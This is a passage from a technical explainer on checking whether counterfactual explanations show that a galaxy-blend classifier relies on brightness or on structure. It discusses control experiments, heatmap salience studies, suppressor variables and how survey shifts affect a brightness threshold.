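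CLEAR Image can't separate brightness from structure directly, because a segment that contains a galaxy contains both its light and its shape. But the same kind of equation works with other variables. Let $u$ be 1 at the high flux level and 0 at the low one, and let $v$ be 1 for two galaxies and 0 for one. An invented network that accepts either cue could have the logit

$$\ell=-2.0+3.2\,u+3.0\,v$$

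This gives a logit of +1.2 for a bright single galaxy and +1.0 for a faint pair, so either cue is enough alone. The four-image design provides both values directly. The interaction is zero here because it would be negative only if the logit levelled off once one cue was present. Detecting overdetermination therefore requires checking the sign of each logit as well as the interaction.

Such a network still mislabels bright isolated galaxies, so the brighter counterfactual reveals a fault, but it does not show that the network ignores structure.

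### Brightness that comes from the generator

If blended galaxies are usually brighter in the generator's training images, a latent-space step that adds a slight bulge or a second peak may also brighten the whole galaxy. The classifier might respond only to the peak, but if the peak is too close to the centre for the source detector to separate, the edit still counts as "brightened, no second source".

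*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about street scenes. When a diffusion model adds a blob that resembles a bus, the classifier may react to the change in the distribution of pixel values without recognising a bus, though a viewer may conclude that the bus changed the output. Similarly, the extra light that a viewer sees in the galaxy case may have had no effect on the classifier.

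To test this, the astronomer can apply the uniform change and the remainder from the brightness fit separately to the reconstruction, then run the classifier on each result. The logits below are invented.

| Image | Logit if the peak matters | Logit if the flux matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, unedited | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Uniform brightness change only | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Remainder only | +0.3 | −1.9 |
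| Full edit | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In the middle column, the extra light had almost no effect, even though it accounted for 97 per cent of the squared change. The image with only the rest of the edit may look unnatural, so the result is more convincing if the pattern holds across many galaxies. If neither part changes the label alone but the full edit does, the classifier is responding to the combination of cues.

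As another check, the astronomer trains a second network on images in which both classes have the same distribution of total flux, so brightness doesn't help distinguish them. The astronomer then runs the same search with the same generator. If the edits for this control network also brighten lone galaxies, the brightening comes at least partly from the generator or the distance measure.

Spanos and colleagues avoid training their editor on the classifier's dataset, because that would transfer the dataset's biases to the edits. Instead, they use an existing Stable Diffusion model to insert, remove or replace objects they specify. This model may still be biased, and they claim only that any bias stays the same across their experiments. A model trained mostly on everyday photographs may also draw faint galaxies badly. For galaxies, a better solution is to train the generator on simulated images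 in which flux and the number of galaxies vary independently.

#### Brightness changes that work only locally

Even when the extra light does change the label, the cause may be a quirk in the classifier. Bender and colleagues point out that keeping an edit realistic doesn't guarantee a robust response. The search may use small local variations in the classifier's output that don't reflect its behaviour over a wider range. For example, a galaxy labelled "isolated" might become "blended" when brightened by 12 per cent, but "isolated" again when brightened by 50 per cent.

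Plotting the logit after multiplying the galaxy's light by 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 would distinguish reliance on flux from a quirk. If the network relies on flux, the logit should rise over most of the range, whereas a quirk would appear as a narrow bump. The noise has to stay at its original level, as in the four-image design.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals that are consistent with the data from those that are consistent with what the model has learned about the data. To measure consistency with what the model has learned, it generates samples that the model scores highly for the target class and compares the counterfactual with them. For a network that relies on flux, these samples could include bright single galaxies even if the training data contained very few.

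### Many edits for the same image

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* notes that, in principle, any image that changes the classification is a counterfactual, and that its quality depends on how close it is to the original. If a network classifies by total flux, then uniform brightening, widening the disc, brightening the core or adding a neighbour will each change the label if it adds enough flux. An explanation that shows only one of these changes may suggest that the network relies specifically on the disc, the core or the neighbour.

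Requiring a counterfactual to be close to the original image doesn't always narrow the choice to a single edit. V-CECE finds the set of object changes that turns one image into another with the least total change, but Spanos and colleagues state that other sets may involve equally little change, and that part of the set may be enough to change the class. Adding a causal model doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that causal models compatible with the same observed data and causal diagram can produce different counterfactual images.

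One response is to produce several different edits. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced a way to do this for any differentiable model, with examples such as loan decisions. For images, SCE blocks the areas changed in one edit when it searches for the next. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, whose authors include the lead developer of SCE, acknowledges that this fails when features overlap because one of them is global. Total flux and galaxy structure overlap in this way.

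An astronomer can make the edits by arithmetic instead of blocking areas, and compare how much extra flux each one needs to change the label. If the label changes after about 40 per cent more flux whether the light goes into the core, the outskirts or a neighbour, the common factor is the flux. If brightening a neighbour takes only 10 per cent and a uniform brightening takes 150 per cent, the network responds much more strongly to the neighbour.

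People may also misread a counterfactual because they expect a larger edit. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to correct images of handwritten digits and doodles that a classifier had got wrong. People made meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the other class. These were larger than the minimal, label-changing edits that many algorithms are designed to make. An astronomer asked to turn an isolated galaxy into a blend would probably draw a complete second galaxy, so they might overlook a faint extra peak in a minimal edit and notice only the brightening.

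### Salient features and the heatmaps that highlight them

Recent experiments suggest that a heatmap does little to confirm that a classifier relies on brightness, even if it agrees with a brighter counterfactual by assigning high importance to the bright pixels.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether heatmaps highlight features because those features are informative or because they stand out. For the first experiment, they made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark predicted the class. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version.

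The second experiment, which used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, is closer to the galaxy case because it changed the lightness of whole images. In the version where lightness was an informative cue, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. They gave all the other images the same standard distribution of lightness.

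The networks trained with an informative cue did learn to use it. Their AUROC was much lower when the cue no longer predicted the class:

| Cue during training | Tested with the same cue | Tested with an uninformative cue | Tested without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Lightness | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Clark and colleagues then applied five heatmap methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each watermarked image, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for networks trained on each of the three versions of the dataset, including those trained without watermarked images. It was around 1 for the same area in images without a watermark.

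The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a classifier, also gave higher values where there was a watermark.

The lightness experiment gave a similar result. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness channel when the test image was brighter and less when it was darker, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes in lightness only for networks trained on data where lightness predicted the class, as a method should if it reflects what the network has learned.

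These results come from small convolutional networks and default settings, so other designs might do better. The differences between informative and uninformative watermarks were also statistically significant, although very small. Still, the lightness experiment is direct evidence against using these heatmaps to confirm a brightness shortcut. Galaxies are bright objects on a dark background, and a heatmap would probably highlight them for that reason alone. The study doesn't undermine the finding about the source tag on horse photographs, because targeted edits in the original work also confirmed it.

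#### Does the result carry over to counterfactuals?

Clark and colleagues tested only feature attribution methods, which assign importance scores to pixels or channels, so their numbers don't apply to counterfactuals. There is also reason to expect counterfactuals to behave differently, because they have to change the output, while a heatmap can highlight a feature that has no effect on it. If a network ignores total flux, brightening alone won't change its label. Salience could still affect the edits indirectly if the generator changes conspicuous features more readily than subtle ones. To find out, someone would have to repeat the lightness experiment with counterfactuals, using networks trained with and without the informative cue.

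A different problem does carry over. A suppressor is a feature that doesn't predict the class but helps a classifier to remove noise from another feature that does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works this out for two features. The first, $x_1$, contains the class signal plus noise. The second, $x_2$, contains only noise, which has a correlation $c$ with the noise in $x_1$. The best linear classifier subtracts some of $x_2$ from $x_1$ to cancel the noise. The closest counterfactual lies at a right angle to the classifier's boundary, so it changes both features in the ratio

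$$\frac{\Delta x_2}{\Delta x_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. In the paper's plotted example, $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, which gives a ratio of −1.01. The counterfactual changes the uninformative feature as much as the informative one, in the opposite direction.

Brightness could play this role for galaxies. Suppose the core is equally bright on average in "isolated" and "blended" galaxies, and a network classifies them by the extra light beside the core. Some of that light comes from the galaxy's own outskirts, which are brighter when the core is brighter. The network can correct for this by subtracting a fraction of the core's brightness. An edit from "isolated" to "blended" would then add light beside the core and dim the core, and an edit in the other direction would brighten the core. The network uses brightness, but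 only to measure structure more accurately.

The direction of the change distinguishes this correction from a shortcut. A brighter core raises the logit for "blended" if the classifier uses total flux as a shortcut, but lowers that logit if the classifier is making the correction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real-world outcome, so a counterfactual that changes one is a poor guide to what causes that outcome.

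### When brightness is legitimate evidence

Even if the network uses brightness, doing so may be justified. When two galaxies overlap almost completely, brightness may be the only evidence of blending left in the image. A network that is more likely to label an unusually bright source "blended" could be making the best use of its data.

Clark and colleagues write that shortcut learning is "not inherently problematic", because what matters is whether the relationship the model learned stays the same between training and use. They give the example of a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and visible changes in medical images. The changes don't cause the symptoms, but a model can use them to predict the diagnosis. The prediction should work for new groups of patients as long as the biology is the same.

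In the galaxy case, adding an equally bright neighbour always makes a galaxy 0.753 magnitudes brighter. But a brightness threshold also depends on how bright the isolated galaxies in the sample are, which can change with the survey or the selection of galaxies.

In the earlier threshold calculation, magnitudes in each class had a spread of 0.3, and the best threshold lay halfway between the classes, 0.3765 magnitudes from each average. Suppose someone applies that threshold to a new sample in which the galaxies are $\delta$ magnitudes brighter. The share of isolated galaxies that it labels "blended" is

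$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-0.3765}{0.3}\right)$$

For blended images, the minus sign becomes a plus. With equal numbers of both classes, the results are:

| Galaxies brighter by | Isolated labelled "blended" | Blended labelled "blended" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.25 mag | 34% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.50 mag | 66% | 99.8% | 67% |
| 0.753 mag | 89.5% | over 99.9% | 55% |

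In the last row, the isolated galaxies are as bright as the blended ones were in training, so the threshold labels 89.5 per cent of them "blended". The same galaxies would appear this much brighter (0.753 magnitudes) at 71 per cent of the distance, ignoring the effects of redshift. Doubling the exposure time has the same effect if the pixel values are uncalibrated counts.

The threshold and its counterfactuals for a given image are the same in every row. Whether brightness is useful evidence or a shortcut therefore depends on where someone uses the classifier, which the edited images don't show.

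The distinction between true and false counterfactuals doesn't settle whether the classifier relies on brightness either. Delzer and Bender write that a change to a feature with no causal connection to the classes might indicate a shortcut. A brighter lone galaxy is still one galaxy, so it is a false counterfactual. But a classifier that correctly treats brightness as partial evidence will also produce false counterfactuals, because partial evidence sometimes points to the wrong class. These counterfactuals show that the classifier will mislabel some bright lone galaxies, and how many depends on how common such galaxies are.

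### When the counterfactuals show no brightening

Even if 50 edits add neighbours rather than change brightness, the network may still use brightness. The search may have been unable to make or keep a brightness change because of its distance measure, a mask or the generator. For example, DiME missed the background shortcut in Squares.

A more basic problem is that adding a neighbour also adds light. Suppose a network only adds up flux and needs 40 per cent more to label a certain galaxy "blended". If the search adds a neighbour with 40 per cent of the galaxy's flux, the label changes, and the edit looks like one that would change the label for a network that recognises pairs. The astronomer can test this by dimming the whole edited image until its total flux equals that of the original, while keeping the noise the same. If the label returns to "isolated", the edit needed the extra light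 to change the label. If the label stays "blended", the added structure was enough at the original flux.

The number of edits also gives false confidence. If none of 50 edits brightens the image without also changing a related property, the Wilson interval for the share of such edits runs from 0 to 7 per cent. That interval covers only sampling error, and a search that can't change brightness alone will still find no such edits after 5,000 attempts.

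A negative result needs a positive control, which is a network that is known to rely on flux. The astronomer can train one by labelling images according to their total flux and making the number of galaxies unrelated to the label. Together with the flux-matched network described earlier, this gives two comparisons for the same search:

| Control network | Total flux in training | Number of galaxies in training | A reliable search should show |
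|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Determines the label | Unrelated to the label | More light, with or without a neighbour |
| Negative control | Unrelated to the label | Determines the label | A neighbour, without a consistent brightening of the first galaxy |

If the search rarely brightens lone galaxies for the positive control, the absence of such edits for the real network is little evidence that it doesn't rely on flux. The controls are extreme cases, though, so a search that detects a very strong reliance on flux may still miss a weaker one.

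### How developers answer these objections

Researchers who develop counterfactual methods accept many of these problems and have designed ways around some of them. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extends DiDAE, which edits one direction of an embedding at a time, to rank thousands of directions by their effect on a classifier. It counts an edit only if the decoded image changes the real classifier's label and the intended feature has demonstrably changed. This addresses the objection that an explanation shows only one of many possible edits, and the method also works for features that overlap.

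In the paper's main demonstration, a classifier separated freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Looking at the images that most strongly activated each direction led to a direction for trains in general, which did not explain the classifier's decisions. Ranking the directions by verified edits led to one for rail tracks, with 40 verified label changes, which showed that the classifier used the tracks. One round of retraining on the rail-track direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

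In the demonstration, some of the automatic names for directions were misleading. The directions named "bin" and "travelling" actually changed the body of the railway car. A direction named "brightness" could similarly change a galaxy's size as well as its flux. Even when the intended feature has moved, other parts of the decoded image may have changed too, so the flux and structure of the edits still need measuring.

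CLEAR Image addresses a different objection, that an explanation may misdescribe the classifier. For each counterfactual, it compares the probability its equation predicts with the classifier's actual output. In one example, the equation predicted 0.44 and the classifier gave 0.43. A large difference would be a reason not to trust the equation for that image.

An astronomer can test the effect of brightness without a generator by multiplying a galaxy's light by 1.4 and keeping the noise the same. If the label changes, the extra light was enough to change it for that image, whether or not other edits would have changed it too. An unconstrained counterfactual that suggests this test is useful even if it is ambiguous itself.

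### What only new data can settle

Better edits can resolve most doubts about what the network responds to, including overdetermination and brightness added by the generator, but they can't establish how brightness and blending are related outside the training data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues more generally that explanation methods can't answer causal questions, such as whether a feature and the label share a common cause, if they can't distinguish informative features from suppressors.

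Unlabelled images from the new survey don't always show whether it contains brighter galaxies or more blends. In the worked example, isolated galaxies that are 0.753 magnitudes brighter have exactly the same distribution of total flux as the blended images in the training data, so an astronomer who plotted only the flux couldn't tell the two cases apart. The structure in the images would distinguish them when the blended galaxies are far enough apart, but not when they overlap closely.

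The labels may also be wrong. If they come from ground-based images, some galaxies labelled "isolated" will be unrecognised blends, and the hidden neighbour tends to make them brighter. When a network labels such a galaxy "blended", it seems to have made an error because of brightness, although its answer is correct. A counterfactual that starts from this galaxy has the same problem, because the original image already contains two galaxies. Sharper images of the same objects are needed to decide such cases, like the Hubble images that supplied the labels in the COSMOS study.
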